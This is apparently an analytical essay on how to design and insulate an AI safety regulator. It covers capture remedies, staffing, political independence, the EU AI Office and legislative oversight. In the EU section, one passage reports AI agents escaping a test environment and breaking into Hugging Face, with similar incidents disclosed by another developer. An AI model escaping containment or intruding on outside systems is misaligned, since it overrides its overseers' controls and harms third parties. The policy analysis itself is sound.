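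Some concern for the firm's costs is useful, however. An agency that ignored them would demand the last 25 tons from a compliant firm, which would cost society $1 million. Ayres and Braithwaite call a shift away from this behaviour "efficient capture", though it isn't capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition because the public doesn't lose. Ayres and Braithwaite want officials to think it wrong to make unreasonable demands of a cooperative firm or to let an evasive one go unpunished.

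Tripartism makes harmful capture more expensive, because the firm has to win over the group as well as the agency. In the example, permanent evasion is worth $1 million a year to the firm. If the agency and each group cost $300,000 a year to capture, capturing the agency and one group costs $600,000 and is still profitable. With three groups, the cost rises to $1.2 million, which is more than evasion is worth. Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest design is therefore vulnerable, because it gives only one group a seat. They rely on competition to guard against capture, since the group's members could elect new leaders and rival groups could compete for its place. They also point out that some activists are practically impossible to buy.

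The objection that a firm can capture the group has some merit, because the group may depend on donations from the industry, or its staff may hope for jobs there. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups can influence regulation, and that their proposals are unlikely to serve the general welfare.

A group can also be too hostile. Conflict may bring it members and donations, even when cooperation would achieve more. Scholz's 1991 study of workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states found that labour involvement made enforcement less effective. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints to the regulator, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding a group encourages hostility. In the game, a group that cannot tell whether a firm is complying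 does better by always being strict, while an informed group can sue only firms that evade.

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that their general case is theoretical. The closest example they give is workplace safety in Australia, where most states had let elected union representatives accompany inspectors and contest their decisions. AI safety has no natural equivalent of the union, because the people at risk include almost everyone. In an earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), they discuss two ways to choose a group democratically. Political parties could name their preferred groups before an election, or the state could give each citizen a voucher to fund a group and favour the groups that received the most vouchers.

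The right to all of the regulator's information is poorly suited to AI, because a leak could expose a model's weights or instructions for an attack. It would be more practical to let a few cleared experts from the group see the test results and the regulator's reasons, and ask a tribunal to review an approval within 30 days. The deadline matters because an unlimited right to sue could delay safe models for years.

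### Official contrarians

A legislature can also fund official critics of the regulator. *Regulatory Contrarians* (McDonnell and Schwarcz, 2011) describes "contrarians" as officials attached to a financial regulator who have privileged access to it but independent budgets, staff or priorities. They study the regulator and the market and report on shortcomings. They can't overrule anyone, so they depend on persuasion. Existing contrarians include ombudsmen, consumer representatives, investigators and researchers.

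Contrarians are a remedy for what Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's outlook. Officials who agree with the industry may never look for evidence against their view, while a contrarian has a professional reason to look for it. McDonnell and Schwarcz claim only that contrarians can modestly reduce the risk that a regulator fails to adapt. Their caution is appropriate because a regulator can ignore a contrarian's advice, and a contrarian can come to share the regulator's outlook.

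A small office could write the best case against each major AI decision, including refusals, before the regulator made it, and the regulator could publish its reply. This would be inexpensive and is a promising remedy, but the office would need a guaranteed budget and a head whom the regulator could not dismiss. Ordinary examiners also need a way to disagree. GAO reported that FDIC examiners at two banks worried about managers changing their conclusions without consulting them, and it favoured formal meetings at which examiners could give their views first.

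### Review of failures to act

Firms often benefit when a regulator does nothing, and inaction leaves no decision for critics to examine. *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (Livermore and Revesz, 2013) proposes a remedy based on petitions, in which outsiders ask an American agency to make a rule. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which already reviews agencies' draft rules, would also review petitions that agencies had denied or left unresolved. Relying on petitions would limit OIRA's workload and bring in information from outside government. *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* (2013) briefly describes the same proposal.

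HuffPost's *Scrutinizing Inaction* gives the example of coal ash, a waste product of power stations. The Environmental Protection Agency had had a petition to regulate it since early 2004. In December 2008 a dam failed at the Kingston power station in Tennessee and released a huge amount of ash. An earlier review might have led to a rule, but nobody can know whether it would have come in time or prevented the spill.

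In *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?* (2013), Livermore and Revesz argue that OIRA is harder to capture partly because it is a generalist body and its directors have usually been academics. However, OIRA has rarely prompted agencies to act. The Center for Progressive Reform counts only seven letters urging agencies to regulate during George W. Bush's eight years as president. As a White House office, OIRA also answers to the president, who may want the regulator to do nothing.

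Another worry is that companies would file most of the petitions. Walters (2019) followed every petition to three US agencies from 2000 to 2016. Business may have participated more than public-interest groups and individuals, but he found little evidence that it had captured the process.

An AI safety regulator could accept petitions from outside researchers asking it to test a new danger or reopen an approval. A body outside the regulator could require it to give a reasoned answer within, say, 60 days, or a few days in an emergency. Answering petitions takes staff time, which organised campaigns could waste by sending many similar ones, so the regulator should be able to answer those together.

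### An agency of 100 technical staff

Suppose an AI safety regulator needs 100 technical staff and hires mainly from five frontier developers. It must fill all the posts before it can open, and 130 qualified people would apply if there were no cooling-off period. If a two-year ban on working for any of the five developers deterred 40 per cent of these applicants, only 78 would apply, leaving at least 22 posts empty.

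The shortage could last. If a fifth of the staff left each year, a full agency of 100 would need 20 recruits annually. It could easily find them among 30 qualified applicants a year, but the ban would cut the applicants by an assumed 40 per cent, to 18. Even if all of them joined, the agency could sustain only 90 staff, since 18 of those would leave each year. With Kalmenovitz and colleagues' figure of 0.13 per cent, the regulator would lose about one applicant every 25 years. But their figure is for a longer ban on contact, and a ban on employment would deter far more people.

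A narrower ban would cost less. Departing staff could join any developer whose models they had not assessed in the past two years, and the regulator could pay them to wait a year before joining one whose models they had assessed in that time. If ten people a year were paid $300,000 each to wait, it would cost $3 million a year. Raising the pay of all 100 staff by $50,000 would cost $5 million a year and might attract more recruits, but it would do little to stop a developer from rewarding a friendly examiner with a job.

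Rotating examiners between developers would take up staff time and make the narrower ban more restrictive. Suppose 60 of the staff examine developers in five teams of 12, and each examiner changes teams every three years. Twenty would then move each year. If each needed three months to learn a new developer's systems, the regulator would lose the equivalent of five full-time staff. Under the narrower ban, an examiner who had moved within the past two years would have to wait before joining either of two developers, instead of one.

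Recruits should not assess their former employer's models at first. This is easy to arrange if the five developers supply similar numbers of staff, but if one developer supplied half of the 100 recruits, the rule would exclude the people who knew its systems best. The regulator could let those recruits explain the systems to colleagues but give them no say in the decision.

Stronger checks on staff would also deter some applicants. If the simulated 4.1 per cent loss applied here, about five of the original 130 would stay away, leaving more than enough to fill the posts. The regulator could therefore start with strong checks and the narrow ban, then apply a stricter ban to later recruits if it still had more good applicants than posts.

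## Independence from government

The remedies for capture protect a regulator from the firms it oversees, but they do little to stop a minister from overruling it. A regulator can be free from ministers' instructions and still do what industry wants, or be under close political control and be tough on firms because its minister is.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission became weak despite having legal protection from the president. Congress created it in 1972 and allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Politicians who wanted a weaker agency could still cut its budget. Its staff fell from nearly 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007, when companies recalled millions of toys, many of them coated with lead paint.

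Political scientists distinguish formal independence, which is a regulator's freedom from instruction as written in law, from actual independence, which is its freedom in practice. Martino Maggetti (2007) compared 16 regulators in Western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013) studied a larger, worldwide sample and found that both formal independence and the strength of the rule of law made a difference. A statute can therefore help an AI safety regulator resist political pressure, but it isn't enough on its own.

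### The argument for insulation

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone set out the best-known case for putting regulators beyond the reach of politicians in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996). Applied to AI safety, the argument has three premises:

1. Politicians care most about what happens before the next election.
2. Safety depends on commitments that outlast elections.
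3. A body that politicians cannot instruct or dismiss can keep those commitments.

If all three are true, a legislature that wants safe AI should give up some of its own control.

The approval rule shows why short horizons matter. With the earlier values of H = 100 and D = 5, a model should be approved only if its chance of being dangerous is below 4.8 per cent. Suppose the harm is spread evenly over ten years, while the loss from a refusal comes at once. A minister who expects to leave office in two years, and ignores everything after that, counts only 20 of the 100 units of harm and would approve a model with up to a 20 per cent chance of danger (5/25).

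There is good evidence that voters encourage this behaviour. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) studied American spending on natural disasters and found that voters rewarded presidents for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. But officials can be short-sighted too, because the head of an agency may serve for five years and then want another job. Independence therefore makes the head plan further ahead only if the term is long and the next employer isn't a developer or the government.

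A government may sincerely announce a strict rule and then drop it when a popular product is ready for release. Firms expect this, so they invest less in complying unless they think the commitment will last. Suppose a safety system costs a developer $80 million and saves it $20 million a year in penalties for five years, as long as the rule survives. If an election after two years has a 50 per cent chance of ending the rule, the expected saving is $70 million and the developer won't build the system. If a regulator insulated from political pressure cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the expected saving is $94 million and the investment is worthwhile.

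The objection to fixed rules is that AI safety rules ought to change. A test that is adequate this year may be useless next year, and a regulator that keeps it for the sake of credibility will protect nobody. A new government may also have won votes by promising to weigh safety and innovation differently. The commitment should therefore be to preventing catastrophes, an aim that can be permanent even if every test changes, and to a fair procedure for revising the tests.

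Most of the evidence that insulated bodies keep their commitments comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that developed countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. In a study of up to 72 countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in industrial countries. In developing countries, the turnover rate of central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation. Adam Posen objected that strong opposition to inflation in a country may produce both low inflation and an independent central bank, in which case independence isn't the cause of the low inflation.

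Even if central bank independence lowers inflation, the result may not carry over to AI. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so the public can see when a central bank is failing. An AI safety regulator could fail for years without anyone noticing, and independence would then protect its mistakes as well as its good decisions.

### The loss of democratic control

Majone recognised that independence weakens democratic control. He thought unelected bodies were legitimate when they tried to make society as a whole better off, and that elected politicians should decide who gains at whose expense. He also wanted narrow statutory aims, published reasons and review by courts, so that an independent regulator would still answer for its conduct.

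AI safety involves decisions on both sides of his line. Estimating the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon is a technical task, but deciding how much risk the public should bear for faster medical research is political, because some people will receive the benefits and others may suffer the harm. An expert who sets the values of H and D is making a political choice, and voters who disagree with it can't remove the expert.

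The most defensible arrangement is for politicians to set those values openly and in general terms, and to protect the officials who apply them to particular models from political pressure. The Commons committee's plan divides the work roughly this way. This reduces the risk of an unaccountable regulator, because Parliament could change the limits without having to win an argument about each model.

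Governments may also need a way to intervene in an emergency. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can direct the Bank on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. A similar power over an AI safety regulator would let ministers act quickly and force them to take public responsibility, which they could avoid by exerting the same influence in a private call to the regulator's head.

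### Favouring or punishing particular companies

A government may also want to use a strict regulator against its opponents. When one body must approve every frontier model, a minister who controls it can reward a friendly developer with a quick decision and punish a critical one with more tests. The critical developer would struggle to prove the motive, because a careful regulator might order the same tests. Winning in court may not help either, because if the case takes a year and the model is obsolete in nine months, the developer will already have lost its sales.

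American broadcasting gives an early example. In September 1972 President Nixon was recorded saying that *The Washington Post*, which was investigating Watergate, would have trouble renewing its television licences. People with ties to Nixon later helped to challenge the company's licences in Florida. The company kept them, but its share price fell sharply while the challenges were pending. The threat was frightening even though the Federal Communications Commission, which issued the licences, was formally independent and the president could not simply order it to refuse renewal.

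AI companies have reason to worry about a regulator that lacks independence from government. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures the following month. The government was using its powers as a customer, and a licensing power would have let it affect the company's private customers as well.

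This is a stronger reason for insulating the regulator than politicians' short time horizons, but it only justifies keeping politicians out of individual cases, not freeing the regulator from the government's general policy. Since 1998 it has been a crime in the United States for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An AI law could apply the same ban to decisions on particular models, and require the regulator to use the same tests for similar models and to explain any delay in writing.

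### Trump v. Slaughter

American law now severely limits how far Congress can insulate a regulator from the president. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. A statute let him remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

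On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that the restriction on removal is unconstitutional. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the same restriction in 1935. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. In his view, officials who exercise that power act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will.

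The majority thought this increased accountability. Voters can't dismiss an FTC commissioner, but they can dismiss a president who appoints bad ones, and they know whom to blame if only one person is in charge. Roberts also denied that independent agencies are free from politics, arguing that protecting them from the president often just makes them more obedient to Congress.

Some evidence suggests that clear responsibility helps voters hold governments accountable. G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten (1993) compared elections in 19 democracies and found that voters punished governments more for a weak economy where it was clear who was responsible. This is harder for voters to do with AI safety, because they can't observe a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe as they can a recession. They also choose a president on many issues at once, and can't vote against one in a final term.

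Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, argued that the Constitution does not mention a power to remove officials and leaves the matter to Congress and the president. Congress had been creating commissions with limits on removing their members since 1887, usually without presidential objection. Sotomayor warned that people and firms had relied on some decisions being based on expertise and law rather than political favour. She expected the ruling to affect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, among other agencies. That commission is one of the closest existing models for an AI safety regulator, and Trump had already dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

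In a separate case decided the same day, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection from removal at will for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to remove one governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage applications, which she denied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court's reason was the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the early national banks that Congress kept out of full presidential control.

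Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should qualify for the exception. Majone's argument does not justify that limit, since politicians can be as tempted to relax safety rules before an election as to cut interest rates. But the exception is based on history, and an AI safety regulator has no eighteenth-century predecessor.

### What Congress can still use

An American AI safety regulator would almost certainly exercise executive power as the Court understands it. The majority's examples of this power are writing binding rules, deciding cases against firms and suing in court. If Congress gave the regulator these powers and protected its head from dismissal, the courts would probably strike down the protection and leave the powers in place, as the Supreme Court has done with other agencies. The President would then directly control a powerful regulator that Congress might never have chosen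 to create on those terms. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, saw this danger in existing agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes his view that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take back those agencies' powers.

Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that lawyers paid too much attention to whether a president can remove an agency's head. She thought an agency's funding, its staff's expertise, limits on the jobs staff can take after leaving, and its relations with other agencies could matter as much, especially when a well-organised industry faces a scattered public. The decline of the Consumer Product Safety Commission is good evidence for her view. Most of the tools she describes are still available, though a president who can dismiss the regulator's head can weaken several of them.

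Senate confirmation lets senators reject an unsuitable nominee, but it gives them no say once the person is in office. Congress can also set qualifications for the job. After the poor response to Hurricane Katrina, it required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership. An AI law could require technical experience and exclude anyone who had recently worked for a frontier developer. Such requirements rule out obvious cronies, but a qualified regulator can still simply do what the president wants.

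Voting rules may give more protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to agree, before a commission acts. The effect depends on what happens when the commission can't act. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to approve a model that its own scientists consider dangerous. If the president dismisses two members who object, only three remain, and the commission can't approve the model until the Senate confirms a replacement. If the commission needed four votes to block a model, the same dismissals would leave it unable to block any model.

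Under the first version, a president or a Senate could stop all such approvals by leaving seats empty. The rule should therefore apply only to models that have failed a serious test, and the commission should be able to clear ordinary models by a simple majority.

Funding outside the annual budget protects a regulator from Congress more than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress can't cut it in a yearly spending bill. But in February 2025 its acting head, whom Trump had chosen, declined to request the next instalment. Industry fees would put the regulator under the pressure for speed that the FDA has experienced. A fixed multi-year appropriation, with a legal duty to spend it on testing, would at least make a deliberate cut easier to challenge.

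Reporting duties can discourage interference by exposing it. Congress could require the regulator to publish its scientists' advice on each model and to disclose any White House contact about it. A president could still reject the advice, but would have to do so publicly. The ban on interfering in individual cases would also be worth including. However, the Court's reasoning gives a president grounds to challenge it, because the ban limits the president's control over officials who exercise executive power.

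Placing the regulator under Congress offers the strongest protection but gives it weaker powers. The majority accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions. GAO is one, and the president can't dismiss its head. Congress could set up a similar office to test frontier models, investigate incidents and publish its findings. The office could not license or fine developers, so an executive agency would still have to do that. But a president who wanted to ignore a danger would no longer control the only body that measured it.

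Where the regulator sits within the executive branch also matters. A separate agency would have its own budget request and make its own public statements, which a regulator inside the Commerce Department would not. But neither arrangement now guarantees that an agency exercising executive power will be independent of the president.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union chose to put its frontier AI regulator inside its executive. The AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it is part of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and runs trade and industrial policy. The Commission employs the office's staff and imposes the fines. Because the Commission must be independent of national governments, no single government can give the office orders, but no comparable safeguard makes the office independent of the commissioners.

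Since 2 August 2026 the office has had stronger powers over developers than any American body. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and ask for access to source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can require a developer to reduce a risk or, in the worst case, withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to fines for refusing to hand over data or allow access to a model, according to a Croatian news report (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*).

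The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and those inside very large platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and can formally warn it of a danger. The panel can't order an investigation, but its warning would make it harder for commissioners to quietly ignore a risk.

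The office has few people for this work. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 staff at the end of July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on the safety of advanced models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

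Commission rules have made it hard for the EU AI Office to recruit. In 2025, its salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, far below what leading developers pay, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Applicants had to be EU citizens and wait months for a decision, and some took other jobs while they waited. The office's budget was €46.5 million, while Britain's AISI had started with £100 million and could hire people of nearly any nationality. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI that year. The office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience.

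An agency outside the Commission could have set its own pay and hiring rules. AISI partly did so while remaining inside a British department. The AI Office therefore most lacks managerial freedom, which a government can grant without giving up control over policy.

So far the office has only asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that leading developers had to explain their security, outside testing and monitoring, and that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

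The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. In July, AI agents running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that developers had sent incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, a problem that independence from politicians would not have solved.

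Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only the requests for information. It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a *New York Times* report that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, while Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment.

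Critics want the office to move faster. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called enforcement inadequate, and an open letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. But four months is a short time. Christoph points out that when the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened several cases quickly but imposed no fines in those cases during the first year.

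Politics could also explain the caution. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The commissioners who decide whether to fine OpenAI must also consider American tariffs. There is no public evidence that such threats have delayed an AI case, but an outsider could not tell whether a delay was legal or diplomatic. The Commission could make this clear by publishing the AI Office's recommendation in each case alongside its own decision.

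By 2000, Majone was already arguing that the Commission was becoming too political to be a credible regulator, and that independent European agencies should take over some of its work. A separate AI agency would be better protected from trade disputes, but it would lack the Commission's political weight, which may be useful against companies backed by the American president.

### Spain's AESIA

Spain was the first EU country to create a dedicated AI supervisor. The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) opened in A Coruña in 2024, with plans for about 80 staff. It is attached to the ministry for digital transformation, whose secretary of state for AI chairs it. Its first director, Ignasi Belda, took office in 2024, and Alberto Gago replaced him in 2025. The agency had little time to build a reputation of its own under Belda, though his early departure doesn't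 prove political interference.

The AI Office supervises frontier models, so AESIA is not a single regulator of them. AESIA also supervises only some uses of AI in Spain. A draft law that the government approved in March 2025 would divide the work between AESIA, the data protection agency and the authorities for banking, insurance, financial markets, courts and elections.

Spain's data protection agency has much stronger legal protection than AESIA. EU law requires data protection agencies to act with complete independence, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken the law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. The AI Act requires national supervisors to use their powers independently and impartially, but it does not give their heads the same guarantees. European legislators could have given AI supervisors the protection that the US Supreme Court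 has now denied to the FTC, but they chose weaker protection.

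## Accountability to elected bodies

In most democracies, a regulator that ministers cannot instruct answers mainly to the legislature. Legislators cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they rely on the regulator's explanations, auditors' findings and complaints from outside government.

### What counts as accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Besides the legislature, an AI safety regulator's forums could include courts, auditors and professional bodies, even though none of these gave the regulator its task.

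Accountability differs from control, responsiveness and publicity, though people often confuse them. Control is broader because it includes orders given in advance. A minister who tells a regulator how much risk to accept controls it without asking it to justify anything. A regulator is responsive if it takes account of what people want, for example by consulting charities and developers on a draft rule. This happens before a decision, while accountability comes afterwards. Publicity means information is available. A regulator could publish all its test results on its website without anyone having the job of reading them or the right to an answer.

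Bovens thinks the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The head of an AI safety regulator might testify to a committee every month and answer every question, but have a fixed term and lead an agency that is funded by industry fees and whose decisions nobody can overturn. By Bovens's standard, this regulator is not accountable if nothing can happen to it. But he also counts informal consequences, such as publicity that ruins a career, so the hearings could amount to accountability if the head cares about public criticism.

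Embarrassment does have some effect on regulators. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024) cites a former chair of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, who said yearly sessions with MPs affected how Ofcom thought about its business plan. Another witness, the academic Andreas Kokkinis, called this a weak form of accountability because committees have "no hard powers" over regulators. Embarrassment works best on officials who expect the committee to notice their mistakes, but few legislators could find one in an evaluation of an AI model.

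Lindberg has counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of accountability in the academic literature, and objects that defining it as a relation between an actor and a forum blurs the line between accountability and other limits on power. The objection has some force, because if bad publicity counts as a consequence, almost every public body is accountable to the press. A legislature that wants to hold the regulator to account through more than publicity should make sure it can impose at least one formal consequence.

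### Procedures and expiry dates

Legislators can exert much of their control over a regulator before it makes any decisions, by setting the procedures it must follow. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that after a coalition passes a law, officials may pursue their own aims, and a later majority may push the agency in a new direction. Procedural duties reduce both risks. A regulator that must announce a draft rule, collect comments and answer them with evidence cannot surprise the legislature, and the groups that the coalition wanted to protect have time to object.

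Who bears the burden of proof can strongly affect results. The 1962 drug law put that burden on companies, but a 1976 law on toxic chemicals required the Environmental Protection Agency to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. In 1991 a court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos because the agency had not met that burden. An AI law would favour caution if it made developers prove safety, or release if it made the regulator prove danger, and it would do so under later governments too.

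Procedures also have a democratic drawback, because they tie the regulator to the wishes of past voters. They don't replace later oversight either, since legislators sometimes still have to intervene for the procedures to work (Hall and Miler 2008).

An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a law. This suits AI, where a sensible rule may be obsolete in two years, but it also lets opponents end the regulation just by blocking its renewal. In July 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew a programme that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorists. One senator objected to a quick vote, the law lapsed, and the government lost its power to inspect the plants. A developer that wanted looser AI regulation could exploit the same weakness. It would be safer to put expiry dates on particular tests and thresholds rather than on the whole law, and to keep expired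 ones in force until the regulator replaces them.

### Budgets, hearings, auditors and courts

Once a regulator has acted, a legislature can punish it most directly through its budget. In 1980, during a dispute over the FTC, Congress let the agency's funding lapse, and the FTC closed for a day. But a budget cut is a poor way to punish a safety regulator. If an AI regulator missed a dangerous model because it had too few testers, cutting its budget would make the next mistake more likely.

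Hearings are inexpensive and public, but their usefulness depends on what the members already know. Audit offices can supply some of that knowledge. Britain's National Audit Office can examine how efficiently and effectively regulators use their resources, but its head told the Lords committee that it could not afford to audit every major regulator every three years. Bovens notes that auditors and ombudsmen usually can't enforce their own recommendations, so parliament has to press the minister, who then presses the agency.

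Courts can overturn a regulator's decision, and they judge it against more precise standards than a committee does. But they decide whether the regulator acted lawfully, not whether it judged the danger well. American courts are also much more willing to review what an agency does than what it fails to do. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. A developer could therefore easily challenge a refusal, while a citizen who thought the regulator had ignored a dangerous model would struggle to get a court to hear the case.

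### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways of overseeing an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules and channels that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms because patrols waste time on decisions nobody objects to, while responding to complaints takes legislators little effort and lets them take credit for helping. A lack of routine inspections therefore did not necessarily mean that Congress was neglecting its duty.

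Congress does more routine monitoring than this theory suggests. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe committees spending considerable resources on watching agencies, often but not only in response to complaints. Routine monitoring may still be too rare, since the work is tedious and every legislator benefits if someone else does it.

A complaint also has to be believable. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines what legislators can learn from reports they cannot easily check. A complaint is more informative if making a false one would harm the person complaining, or if that person wants the same thing as the legislator. A frontier developer's complaint about a refusal usually meets neither condition.

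The greater problem for AI safety is that some mistakes produce no complaint. Suppose a regulator approves 40 models a year, two of them wrongly. Each of those two has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm within the year, and if it does, there is a 25 per cent chance that someone traces the harm to the model and complains. The legislature then has about a 5 per cent chance of hearing about at least one of the mistakes that year. If auditors re-examined ten of the 40 approvals at random, they would have a 44 per cent chance of including at least one of the mistakes. Even if they recognised only half of the mistakes they examined, they would have a 24 per cent chance of finding at least one.

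If the regulator wrongly refused two models, their developers would complain immediately. The legislature would hear of both refusals but probably of no wrongful approvals, and might conclude that the regulator was too strict. In medicine the bias went the other way. Alexander Schmidt, the head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could find no case of Congress investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

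Even visible harm may appear too late for legislators to prevent lasting damage. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)* (2024), Lord Cromwell, a member of the Lords committee, said that English water stayed cheap and clean for years, so the regulators largely left the companies alone. Investors used financial methods that the regulators did not understand, and the companies put off investment and discharged sewage into rivers. By the time campaigners, journalists and the committee had exposed this, the repairs would probably take 25 years. A similar delay in AI regulation could be worse, since rivers can recover but the release of a model's weights is permanent.

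AI's faults may also be harder for outsiders to notice. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, as saying that it is getting harder to understand why models act as they do. An AI safety regulator therefore needs regular patrols, supplemented by complaints. Complaints are most useful for near misses, which outside researchers and developers' staff can report before anyone suffers serious harm.

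### Did Congress control the FTC?

When a committee rarely questions a regulator, the regulator may be acting as it likes, or it may be following the committee's wishes so carefully that nobody needs to intervene. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran tried to distinguish these possibilities in a 1983 study of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In the 1970s the FTC had proposed ambitious rules, including limits on television advertising to children. Congress attacked the agency at the end of the decade, and many observers concluded that the agency had escaped control.

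Weingast and Moran argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been following the wishes of its congressional overseers all along. The Senate subcommittee responsible for the FTC had supported an active agency until many of its members left in the late 1970s, and their successors wanted less regulation. Weingast and Moran compared the senators' voting records with the kinds of cases the FTC opened between 1964 and 1976, and found that the mix of cases changed with the senators' views. They argued that hearings were rare because the threat of punishment was enough to make the agency follow the subcommittee's wishes.

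Terry Moe replied in 1987 that Weingast and Moran had not shown how a subcommittee could make an agency obey when the agency knew more than the subcommittee and others also had power over it. The president appoints the FTC's chair, courts can block its rules, and its staff have their own views. The FTC became more active after two highly critical reports in 1969, under chairs President Nixon appointed. A change in public opinion could have affected both the senators and the FTC, in which case the correlation between the senators' views and the FTC's actions would not show that the senators controlled it. Moe's own 1982 study had found that the FTC and two other commissions behaved differently under different presidents.

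Moe's criticism is strong, because a correlation with one overseer means little if the study leaves out the others. But Weingast and Moran were right that holding few hearings does not prove neglect. A better test for an AI regulator would track specific committee criticisms and check whether the regulator changed its methods afterwards, and whether a minister or court had asked for the same change. Even strong influence by a subcommittee would not amount to control by the legislature, since legislators often join a subcommittee because they have a special interest in its subject.

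### Is a single regulator easier to hold to account?

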